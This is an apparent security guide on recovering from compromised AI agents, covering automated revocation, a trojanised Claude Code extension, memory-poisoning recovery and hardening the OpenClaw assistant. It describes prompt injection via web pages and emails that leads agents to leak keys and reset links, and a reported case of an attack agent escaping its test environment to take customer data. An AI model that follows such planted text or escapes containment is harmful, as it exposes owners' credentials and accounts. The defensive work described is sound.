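Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that five minutes was one observed case, not an average. Sources differ on the software involved, though the response would be the same either way. GitGuardian's article treats the intrusion as part of an ARTEX campaign, while Cybersecurity360 says Microsoft attributed it to agentic software in general.

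Google described a slower intrusion, in which attackers needed 15 minutes to get from a compromised account to deep system access. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that a group called Storm-0940 gained privileged access in under three hours by guessing passwords, with more than 151,000 failed sign-ins. An attacker with a valid secret doesn't need to guess, so an alarm that counts failed sign-ins would not go off.

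An attack on the example laptop could take less than five minutes, because a hijacked agent there already has a secret. The attacker's agent in Microsoft's case spent part of its five minutes finding one.

### Steps that have to be automatic

Suppose an attacker copies the 3-gigabyte customer database at 10 megabytes per second, which takes five minutes. If an alarm goes off after 20 seconds and software disables the key 10 seconds later, the attacker gets 300 megabytes, a tenth of the data. If a person has to notice the alarm first and takes ten minutes, the attacker gets everything.

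Software has to stop the agent's session, close its outbound connections and suspend its credentials. It also has to send logs to another machine as the agent works, so that some of the evidence is already safe when the session is stopped. Finding anything the attacker left behind to get back in and choosing a clean backup require judgement, but they can wait a few hours once the attacker has lost access.

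GitGuardian's article likewise argues that revocation should be automatic because a ticket queue and a weekly change window are far too slow. It also advises teams to find out which applications depend on a credential before replacing it, to avoid an outage. Nobody can do that research in five minutes, but teams can follow both pieces of advice by doing it in advance. The research is much easier if no other program uses the agent's credentials. Where the service offers the choice, the software should suspend a credential rather than delete it, so that a person can quickly reverse a mistake.

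False alarms limit how much automation people will tolerate. The detector in the earlier example raised about 105 false alarms for each true one, and a company that cut off an agent at every alarm would soon turn the detector off. An alert that someone has used a canary credential is much more reliable, so it could justify suspending all of the agent's access. A weaker signal might justify only pausing the agent's outbound connections until somebody checks the alert.

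There is some evidence that decoys work against ARTEX. According to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”*, Microsoft found that decoy systems and fake credentials reduced attack traffic and detected it accurately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says tools like ARTEX interact with almost everything they find, but warns that later ones may be stealthier.

A burst of malformed requests, like the failed ones to the vault, could also trigger an application's suspension. In Microsoft's case, there would have been about 28 seconds for such a rule to take effect. The rule would also cut off legitimate software that sent malformed requests after a faulty update, so it suits a vault of production keys better than an ordinary service.

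### Finding everything to revoke

The developer should first revoke the credentials that can create other credentials. An attacker who still holds one of these can issue themselves a new key while the developer is revoking the old ones.

Microsoft's *Storm 2949 turned compromised identity into cloud wide breach* (2026) describes an attacker who had taken over user accounts and tried to add new credentials to a service principal, which is an application's identity in Microsoft's cloud. Those credentials would have kept working after the owners recovered their accounts, but the attempt failed because the attacker lacked permission. @IT reports another case in which attackers did add credentials to an application and assigned the Global Administrator role, and changing the password they had started with would not have removed the credentials or the role.

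For this reason, GitGuardian's article recommends checking what an exposed identity created while it was exposed, particularly new keys, accounts and role assignments. For the example laptop, that means searching the cloud provider's log for every action taken with the production key from the earliest date the attacker could have copied it.

Revocation may also take effect late. Some services verify a token's signature without checking with the issuer that the token is still valid, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. The only sure way to confirm revocation is to try the old token at each service.

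Agents also leave credentials in places that people forget to search. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* describes a study by the security company Apiiro. When a developer approves a command with the option "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file in the project. Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file and 2,539 secrets across 1,994 repositories, about 2% of those with such a file. Apiiro also found secrets in chat transcripts, memory files and handoff notes.

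Scanners that look for known key formats often miss these passwords, because a password inside a command may look like any other word. The laptop's developer should therefore read the saved commands as well as running a scanner. Apiiro studied files that developers had published, so the 2% doesn't measure how many private settings files contain secrets.

Skipping a single recovery step, such as replacing stolen credentials, can let an attacker back in. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that the attacker who planted Miasma in 73 Microsoft repositories in June 2026 allegedly used credentials that had been stolen about a month earlier and not replaced.

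### The trojanised Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace offered a trojanised version of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* reports Cursor's statement that this affected at most 5,000 users and that Anthropic did not develop the malicious version. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security says in the article that checking the publisher's name would not have helped, because this was the extension's official listing.

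*Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) explains that the hostile code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. Hall runs Phorion, the security company that found the compromise. The code had the same permissions as the editor and its user, so a sandbox around the agent's shell commands would not have stopped it.

The code added the attacker's key to the list of SSH keys that can be used to log in as the user, then tried to turn on the machine's SSH service, which accepts such logins. It also opened a tunnel from the machine to the attacker's server, through which the attacker could connect back. The tunnel kept running after the user closed the editor, and the code tried to reconnect about every 60 seconds. A startup item relaunched it after a reboot.

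The extension also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. The attacker could have used the names to decide which machines to enter first.

Uninstalling the extension removed the program that had planted these things but left the things themselves. An affected user had to check each of the following:

| Item | What to check |
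|---|---|
| The extension | Whether the editor ever installed version 2.1.313, even if it has since updated |
| Permitted SSH keys | An entry labelled "svc-telemetry" and, because a label is easy to change, the key's fingerprint |
| Startup items | A file with an Apple-style name on a Mac, a scheduled command at reboot on Linux, or a task called SysMon or an entry in the Startup folder on Windows |
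| Running programs | Standalone scripts and outgoing SSH connections |
| The SSH service | Whether it is on, and whether the user turned it on |
| Past logins | SSH logins that appear to come from the machine itself and use the planted key |
| Credentials | Everything the machine could reach, for replacement from a trusted system |

Past logins appear to come from the machine itself because the attacker's traffic arrives through the tunnel.

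The attacker made mistakes that limited the damage. On a Mac, the script tried to check whether SSH was off, but lacked the administrator rights to do so. It received an error message, treated this as a sign that SSH was already on, and skipped the step that would have enabled it. Hall found what looks like a separate mistake in the Windows version. Cursor adds that on most Macs and Windows machines, the extension lacked the rights to turn on SSH. But the planted key would have worked on a machine where SSH was already running.

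With the hosting company's help, Cursor also took the attacker's server offline, which stopped the tunnels on all the infected machines but left the planted keys and startup items in place. Cursor advised users to isolate affected machines, consider rebuilding them and replace their credentials.

Rebuilding a machine like the example laptop is worth the trouble even if every check in the table comes back negative. A positive result proves that the machine was infected, but the checks cover only what analysts found in the extension's code, and anyone who logged in through the backdoor could have added something else.

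Cursor also had to clean up its own service. It removed the malicious version and shut down the whole marketplace, then audited access and found no other tampered extensions. It replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace before reopening it.

### What a checkpoint must contain

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state from which work can resume. The newest checkpoint is normally the best one to use after a crash because it loses the least work, but after a compromise it is also the most likely to contain the attacker's changes. A system that automatically resumes from it may therefore restore the compromise.

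An agent's state has five parts, and restoring only some of them causes its own problems.

| Part | What can go wrong if the restore leaves it out | What to do after a compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The model relies on edits that no longer exist | Keep it as evidence and start a new session |
| Memory | The agent keeps a poisoned entry | Restore a copy from before the first hostile entry |
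| Files, including settings, hooks and installed packages | A hostile hook or package runs again | Restore trusted copies or reinstall |
| Running processes | A hostile program alters the restored files | Stop them all and start fresh ones |
| Outside effects | The agent repeats a payment or forgets a server it rented | Work through a separate log of them |

Developers often use a Git commit as a checkpoint, but it records only the project's tracked files. It doesn't record the hooks in Git's own folder, the installed packages or any files Git is set to ignore, which may include the assistant's local settings. Going back to an earlier commit would therefore leave SANDWORM_MODE's hooks in place.

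The parts of a backup should also come from the same moment. If the harness copies the files at 10:00 and the memory at 10:05, the restored memory may describe a file that the restored project does not contain. Pausing the agent for the few seconds the copying takes avoids this.

A checkpoint cannot include the outside world, but the system can record what the agent does there. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint at 9:55, the agent rents a cloud server at 10:00, and the harness crashes at 10:05. The restored agent has no record of the server and rents another, while the first still costs money. A log kept by the broker would show the first rental. If each request also carries a unique number, a service that supports this can recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out again.

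The broker's lists of revoked tokens and used approvals belong outside the checkpoint, because a restore must never roll them back. If a restore returned the broker to Tuesday's state, a token revoked on Wednesday might work again, and so might a single-use approval that the attacker had already used. The checkpoints also need protection, because the settings, transcripts and memory in them may include passwords.

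### Choosing a known-good state

Suppose another machine backs up the laptop's project files, memory file and assistant settings every night at 02:00, and the agent cannot change the backups. The compromise then happens over three days.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 02:00 | The backup machine saves snapshot A |
| Tuesday 11:20 | The agent reads a hostile page and notes in memory that the team uploads its build logs to a diagnostics site |
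| Wednesday 02:00 | The backup machine saves snapshot B, which contains the note |
| Wednesday 15:00 | The agent reorganises its memory and repeats the claim in a second note |
| Thursday 02:00 | The backup machine saves snapshot C, which contains both notes |
| Thursday 10:05 | A build fails, and the agent uploads the logs, which contain the cloud key |
| Thursday 10:10 | The attacker uses the key to read the customer database |
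| Thursday 10:40 | The cloud provider's warning reaches the developer |

Snapshot A is the most recent one from before the agent read the page. If the developer restores B or C instead and installs a new key, the next failed build could send that key to the attacker, even though C, the newest snapshot, predates the theft by eight hours.

To find this out, the developer checks the network log for the address where the agent sent the build logs, then searches the snapshots for it. The address appears in B and C but not in A. The log of memory writes then gives the exact time of the first note. The developer should also check what else the agent changed in that session, since an attacker who could plant one note might have altered a settings file too.

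Snapshot A is clean only if the attack really began on Tuesday, and the developer can't be certain of that. Going back one more day is worthwhile if

(p₁ − p₂) × L > c

where p₁ is the chance that the newer snapshot is contaminated, p₂ is the chance that the older one is, L is the loss if the attack resumes, and c is the cost of redoing the extra day's work. Suppose the developer puts p₁ at 10% and p₂ at 2%, and that L is $12,000 and c is $500. Going back then avoids an expected loss of $960, which is more than it costs.

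These probabilities are guesses, but the developer can improve them by reading the whole memory file and comparing the settings with the previous day's. If this half-hour check reduces p₁ to 4%, the expected benefit of going back falls to $240, and snapshot A becomes the better choice, which saves a day's work. Reading every entry is practical for a short text file but not for a memory store with thousands of them.

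The backup machine also has to keep snapshots long enough to still have one from before the infection. SANDWORM_MODE could wait 96 hours before starting its second stage, and a nightly backup would run four times in that period. A developer who kept only the last three snapshots would have no clean one left.

### Recovering the good work

Restoring snapshot A discards everything since 02:00 on Tuesday. If the developer works from 9:00 to 17:00 each day, that is 17 hours and 40 minutes of work by the time the warning arrives. The developer can recover most of it from the copy of the later state kept among the evidence.

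The first 2 hours and 20 minutes of that work came before the agent read the hostile page, so the developer can carry it over with little extra checking. The times need to come from a source the agent could not alter, such as the code-hosting site's record of pushes. Git commit dates are unsuitable because whoever makes a commit can set its date.

The developer should review every change from the remaining 15 hours and 20 minutes as if a stranger had written it, and read build files, dependencies and assistant settings with particular care, since these can run code. Retyping the few facts in the agent's memory that are still useful, such as the command that runs the tests, is safer than copying old entries. The agent can relearn anything the developer leaves out.

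The restored memory may then be older than the restored code and give the old location of a folder that has since moved. This is a much smaller problem than a hostile memory entry that survives the restore.

### Effects that no rollback reaches

Restoring the laptop changes nothing on other people's machines. The attacker still has the build logs and whatever customer data they copied after 10:10. Any other key they created or servers they rented with the production key still exist, and the servers keep adding to the bill.

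Each of these effects needs its own remedy. The developer can revoke the keys and shut down the servers. The customers may need to know about the theft, and the law may require the company to tell them or a regulator by a deadline. If the agent had also pushed hostile code, reverting the commit would not remove the code from the machines of colleagues who had already downloaded it, so they would have to go through the same procedure.

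Recovery requires a record of what the agent sent. A developer who restores the laptop before saving the transcripts might never learn which logs the agent uploaded or which customers to warn.

### Checking the result and returning access

Before giving the agent real credentials, the developer can repeat the task that caused the theft in a sandbox with a fake cloud key and no outside connections. The developer gives the agent a failed build to fix and watches whether it tries to upload the logs.

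One clean run is weak evidence that the restored memory is clean. In the memory experiments by Yang and colleagues, a planted text caused the harmful act in about a fifth of later tasks with one memory system. If a surviving entry triggered the act in 20% of tasks and runs were independent, the chance of n clean runs would be 0.8ⁿ, so it would take 14 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. At a rate of 3%, it would take 99. Searching the restored memory for the attacker's address is quicker, but it would miss an entry that named a different address.

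The developer can then restore the agent's access gradually. For the first week, the agent might edit the working copy but contact only its model provider. A week is longer than the 96 hours that SANDWORM_MODE could wait, so a similar delayed stage would probably start before the agent had any valuable credentials. The agent could then get a token that lets it push only to the current repository. Production access should come last and through a broker, so that the new production key never reaches the laptop.

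### Rehearsing the response

A developer can rehearse all of this on a copy of the laptop with fake data and credentials. One person secretly adds a false but harmless memory entry, early enough that several snapshots contain it, and a startup item that only writes a line to a log. They also create an extra credential with the main cloud key, then use that key from another machine. The responder starts with only the alarm, and at the end the two compare what one planted with what the other found.

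The most important measurement is the time from the attacker's first use of each credential until the service refuses it. A page that lists a key as revoked is not enough to show that the service refuses it. The table gives invented results for one rehearsal.

| Minutes and seconds after first use | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:20 | The alarm goes off |
| 0:30 | Software suspends the cloud key |
| 0:50 | The cloud service refuses the key |
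| 14:00 | The responder revokes the push token by hand |
| 31:00 | The responder finds and revokes the extra credential |

Revoking the push token automatically and having software list every credential that the cloud key creates would improve this result far more than a faster alarm, which would hardly help. Averaging how long the three credentials last would hide the problem, because the attacker needs only the one that lasts longest.

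The team should also count the planted items that the responder missed and the legitimate programs that revocation broke, and measure the hours of good work lost and the time until normal work resumed. It should record which snapshot the responder chose and whether it was clean.

The completeness of the credential list is harder to measure, because nobody knows the true total on a real machine. Two people can estimate the total by searching separately and comparing their lists. If one finds 8 credentials, the other finds 6, and 4 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4, or 12. Together they have found 10, so about two are probably missing. The method assumes every credential is equally easy to find, but both people are likely to overlook a password buried in a saved command, so the number missing may well be higher.

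Outside tools can make the exercise more realistic. In November 2026, the software company WorkOS confirmed that a researcher's ARTEX agent had escaped its test environment and taken customer data from an internal sales application. WorkOS blocked internet access to all the internal tools it had built and replaced the credentials for connected services. It also began running ARTEX against its own internet-facing systems. These runs test whether an attacker can get in and whether anyone notices, but the company would still need a separate exercise for restoring an agent's memory after it has been poisoned.

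The developer should repeat the rehearsal whenever the agent gains access to something new, because the list of credentials to revoke will have changed. A rehearsal can also reveal practical problems. For example, if the passwords for the cloud provider and the code-hosting site exist only on the laptop, isolating it will lock the developer out of the accounts needed to revoke its keys.

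## A personal assistant that reads mail, keeps memories and sends messages

An always-on personal assistant is harder to secure than a coding agent. Many coding tasks need neither private data nor messages to outsiders, but the assistant needs private mail, strangers' messages, a memory and the ability to send. It therefore has all three of the properties that, under Meta's Rule of Two, an unsupervised agent should not combine. The developer with the example laptop can read a log, but the assistant's owner may not know whether a shell command is dangerous.

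OpenClaw is a widely used open-source assistant of this kind. Krebs on Security (2026) dates its release to November 2025. Its creator, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, first called it Clawdbot, then Moltbot after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and settled on OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) lists browsing the web, shopping, managing a calendar, editing files and sending email among the tasks it can do for its owner.

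### How OpenClaw runs

A program called the Gateway runs continuously on the owner's computer or on a rented server. It holds the settings, the credentials and the connections to chat services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can also run scheduled jobs, which continue after the conversation that created them ends. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that watches a mailbox for security notices and messages its owner when one concerns a product the owner uses.

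According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the Gateway by default accepts connections only from its own machine and requires a token. A stranger who writes to the assistant gets a pairing code, and the assistant ignores the stranger until the owner approves the code. These defaults stop outsiders from giving the assistant orders directly, but the assistant can still read a hostile email when its owner asks it to check the mail.

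OpenClaw restricts commands far less. It runs them on the host without asking, which its developers describe as a deliberate choice for a single trusted owner. A hijacked assistant can therefore use everything the owner's user account can reach.

### Keys, memory and the optional sandbox

OpenClaw keeps most of its state in one folder in the owner's home directory. The folder contains chat credentials, keys for model providers and session transcripts, and the developers advise owners to assume that anything in it may be secret. The Gateway also keeps the assistant's memory and an index for searching it. Any program that can read the owner's files can therefore copy both the keys and the private conversations.

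The sandbox is optional. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* explains that the sandbox covers commands, file tools and, if the owner chooses, the browser, while the Gateway stays on the host. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* states that commands in the default container have no network access and run without administrator rights. McKerchar notes that the developers call the sandbox an imperfect boundary.

The sandbox protects the owner's files quite well, but an assistant's worst actions mostly involve messages. Even a perfect sandbox would leave the mail and chat connections outside, because the Gateway holds them. According to OpenClaw's documentation of October 2026, an assistant with the messaging tool can by default write to other conversations and on other chat services. An instruction hidden in an email could make a fully sandboxed assistant forward private text over WhatsApp.

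### Changes during 2026

Version 2.0, released in August, fixed several security weaknesses. Setup now blocks a network installation that would let anyone access OpenClaw without logging in. TechSpot reports that the new version keeps requested credentials out of the chat history and the model's context, can fetch them through the password manager 1Password, and cancels a one-time approval if the behaviour of the approved automation changes.

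Setup also searches the machine for the owner's existing AI accounts and keys. This saves a beginner some work, but it also shows how many credentials an ordinary computer holds. Session transcripts moved from separate files into a database, but an attacker who can read the folder can still read them.

The sandbox is still off by default. According to the October documentation, owners are "in good shape" on the default settings, with a few exceptions, such as ready-made container images, which accept outside connections and need a login configured. That assessment is fair for the risk from strangers who contact the Gateway, but it understates the risk from hostile text in the owner's mail.

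### Instances exposed to the internet

Some owners make the Gateway's control panel reachable from anywhere, usually to use it away from home. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found two exposed panels on 11 January 2026, six days after the first release with a control panel. By 7 April the count was 85,478 (Help Net Security, *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*, 2026). Censys reported just over 54,000 in October (Sabin, *Companies are building with AI*, 2026). The figure may have fallen because owners closed their panels or stopped using OpenClaw, or because Censys counted differently.

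Counts of OpenClaw instances depend heavily on the search method. Censys counted 21,639 on 31 January by searching for web pages with the control panel's title under its two earlier names, according to its report *OpenClaw in the Wild*. The security-rating company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances early in the year, but on only 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Claw Times reports that an executive of Cato Networks ran a live Censys search at the RSAC 2026 conference and got almost half a million results. That is nearly six times Censys's April figure, so the search probably matched much more than control panels.

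Censys found that most of the panels exposed in January still required a token for access. However, SecurityScorecard judged 63% of the deployments it observed vulnerable to an attack that takes over the machine, which a token may not prevent.

The sources disagree about whether OpenClaw's default settings are to blame for the exposure. Techzine reports SecurityScorecard's claim that OpenClaw listens on the public internet by default, while Censys and OpenClaw's documentation describe a local-only default. The container images may explain part of the disagreement.

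### The unprotected control panel

Mynavi News' *数千のOpenClawインスタンスがアクセス可能、設定の確認を* (2026) reports that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly reached an open panel without a password and obtained its owner's Anthropic key, Telegram token, Slack credentials and conversation history. He pointed out that an attacker with the same access could send messages in the owner's name on five chat services and run commands.

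The cause was a rule that trusted any connection from the same machine. This is reasonable when the owner sits at that machine, but on a server, owners often put a program called a reverse proxy in front of the Gateway to pass on requests from the internet. The proxy ran on the same machine, so the Gateway treated every visitor as the owner.

Nobody had to trick the model. The current Gateway detects forwarded requests and no longer treats them as local. If the owner has turned logins off, it rejects them.

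Attackers can also get in through add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills. In *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, Fadilpašić (2026) reports several hostile skills, two of which steal passwords and other data from Macs. OpenClaw runs commands without asking, so an owner who installs such a skill may see no warning.

### How a mailbox opens other accounts

Suppose an assistant can read its owner's main mailbox but cannot send, delete or change any mail. An attacker plants instructions in an email, then requests a password reset for the owner's account on a shop's website. The shop emails the owner a reset link. The assistant reads the email and passes the link to the attacker, who sets a new password and signs in.

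The attacker makes the request from their own computer, so the assistant only has to read one message and leak its contents. Blocking outgoing mail does not prevent this if the assistant can still open web pages. A six-digit sign-in code has a million possible values, slightly fewer than 2^20, so two visits to the 1,024-page site described earlier, at 10 bits per visit, are enough to send it.

Codes often expire within minutes, so an assistant that checks the mail once an hour would usually read them too late to use them. One that reads each message as it arrives has plenty of time.

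In the graph of what an agent can reach, the mailbox therefore has an edge to every account that accepts an email as proof of identity. Suppose the mailbox is the recovery address for 40 accounts, and 12 of them also require a passkey or a code from an app on the owner's phone. An attacker who controls the agent can reset the other 28. One of these is an old second mailbox, which the attacker can use to reset 5 more accounts. The owner only gave the agent permission to read mail, but the blast radius includes 33 other accounts.

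The 12 protected accounts are safe only if the second proof is also required to recover them. Some services let a customer who says they have lost their phone recover the account by email, so an attacker with access to the mailbox can take it over again. The attacker can also learn where the owner has accounts from years of receipts and welcome messages.

A signed-in browser gives even more direct access to the owner's accounts. OpenClaw's developers warn that a model controlling one can use every account that is signed in, and they recommend a separate browser profile without a password manager. An assistant connected to its owner's text messages would also receive the verification codes that services send by text.

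### A plan for one household

In this invented example, a family wants an assistant to track school letters, appointments and deliveries, draft replies and order groceries. The owner of the mailbox above is not technical, but a relative can spend an afternoon on the setup. The plan has six measures.

| Measure | What it removes from reach | What it costs in convenience |
|---|---|---|
| A separate machine | The family's files, saved passwords and signed-in browser | Buying and updating the machine, and copying over any file the assistant needs |
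| Its own mailbox, with selected forwarding | The main mailbox and the 33 accounts it opens | Mail from new senders doesn't arrive, and the assistant cannot search old mail |
| Drafts instead of sending | Messages to other people in the owner's name | A few minutes a day, and no replies while the owner is asleep |
| Capped payments | The bank account and the family's usual card | The owner makes large purchases, and an order over the limit fails |
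| Reviewed memory writes | Most lasting changes to later sessions | A weekly reading, and repeated mistakes until then |
| A revocation list on paper | Nothing, but it shortens the time an attacker has | Half an hour to write, and an update with each new connection |

The separate machine can be an old laptop that the relative has erased. It should stay signed out of the family's Apple and Google accounts, since signing in could bring back the synchronised passwords. A separate user account on the family computer costs nothing but gives weaker protection, because a flaw in the operating system could expose everyone's files. The control panel stays reachable only from the machine itself, and the owner talks to the assistant by chat. OpenClaw's guide suggests giving the assistant its own phone number for these chats, so that it never sees the owner's other conversations.

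The forwarding rules matter most. They run at the main mailbox's provider, where the assistant cannot change them, and they forward mail only from listed addresses such as the school's and the dentist's. A rule that forwards everything except mail containing the word "password" would let through a message that says "Here is your sign-in link", though it would be more convenient. Some shops send delivery notices and reset links from the same address, so the owner should forward those notices by hand. The family should also never use the assistant's mailbox as the recovery address for an important account.

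To ensure the assistant only drafts mail, the relative gives it no way to send any. It writes its suggested reply in the chat, and the owner copies the text into an email. This is less convenient than a drafts folder, but some mail services don't let an assistant save drafts without also letting it send mail. The relative also lets the assistant send messages only in its conversation with the owner.

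This check suits the owner much better than a technical prompt would. Someone who cannot judge a shell command can still see that a letter to the plumber shouldn't contain a passport number. Reviewing ten drafts a day at half a minute each takes five minutes, which probably isn't enough to cause the approval fatigue seen among developers.

Ordering groceries requires a web browser, and an assistant that reads mail could leak the mail through it. The relative therefore sets up a second agent for shopping, which gets a typed list from the owner and never sees the mail. It has its own account with one shop and a prepaid card that the family tops up with $150 a month. The card's issuer enforces the limit, so a hijacked agent can waste at most that month's balance. The relative also blocks the two agents from messaging each other, because messages between them would undo the separation.

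The agent that reads mail can use the sample "family" profile in OpenClaw's guide, which runs it in the sandbox and lets it read files but not write them, run commands or use the browser. It proposes new memories in the chat, and once a week the owner adds the ones that are true and useful. The relative has to check that OpenClaw isn't also saving memories automatically, since blocking the tools that write files may not prevent that. The agent should not be able to create scheduled jobs either, because a planted job would outlast the conversation just as a planted memory would.

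The paper list records where to cut off the assistant's mailbox, chat account, model provider key and shop account, and gives the card issuer's telephone number. It contains no passwords. The owner can switch the machine off at the wall, which loses some evidence but needs no expertise, and then work down the list from a phone. Changing the mailbox password may not be enough, because some providers let a program that is already connected keep its access until the owner removes it separately.

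### What an attacker could still do

An attacker who takes over the mail agent can still read the forwarded letters and learn when the family will be away, but the agent has few ways to send this information out. The attacker can more easily mislead the owner, for example with a forged school letter that gives new bank details for a trip. None of the six measures stops the owner from paying, so the family also needs to make a habit of telephoning a known number before paying any new account.

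The plan also depends on the relative. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted the researcher Shea-Blymyer as saying that most ordinary users are unlikely to fully understand the security problems, even though OpenClaw's documentation covers them. The relative could run OpenClaw's command to check for unsafe settings after each update, but a household with nobody to do this would be better off without the assistant.

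### Whether to run one on a main account

Jeremy Turner, head of threat intelligence at SecurityScorecard, which sells security services, compares giving these agents access to everything with "handing your laptop to a stranger on the street". TechRadar's *'The math is simple'* also reports that Microsoft, which sells its own AI assistants, has advised against running OpenClaw on standard personal or work devices.

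Steinberger's project, OpenClaw, presents full access as the normal arrangement for one trusted owner, and its guide includes a sample personal agent with the sandbox off. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said in 2026 that every company needs an OpenClaw strategy, a remark that flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw Threat* quotes mockingly. Huang was arguing for adopting such agents, which companies can do while still giving them separate accounts. TechSpot favors OpenClaw for a different reason, which is that owners keep their data on their own hardware. This is only partly true if they use a hosted model, because its provider receives every message.

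Shea-Blymyer concedes that an assistant becomes more useful as well as more dangerous with each thing it can reach, which is the best argument for connecting it to the main account. An assistant that can search ten years of mail will find a boiler warranty that one limited to forwarded mail would miss. The added risk may be reasonable for somebody who has put passkeys on every important account and checked that none can be recovered by email alone, since a hijacking would then mainly expose private mail.

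Giving the assistant access to the main mailbox is not worth the risk for this household. It would save the owner some forwarding and an occasional search, but it would put 33 accounts within reach of anyone who could fool the model with an email. The same applies to a commercial assistant that runs in the cloud, because the shop would still send its password reset link to that mailbox.
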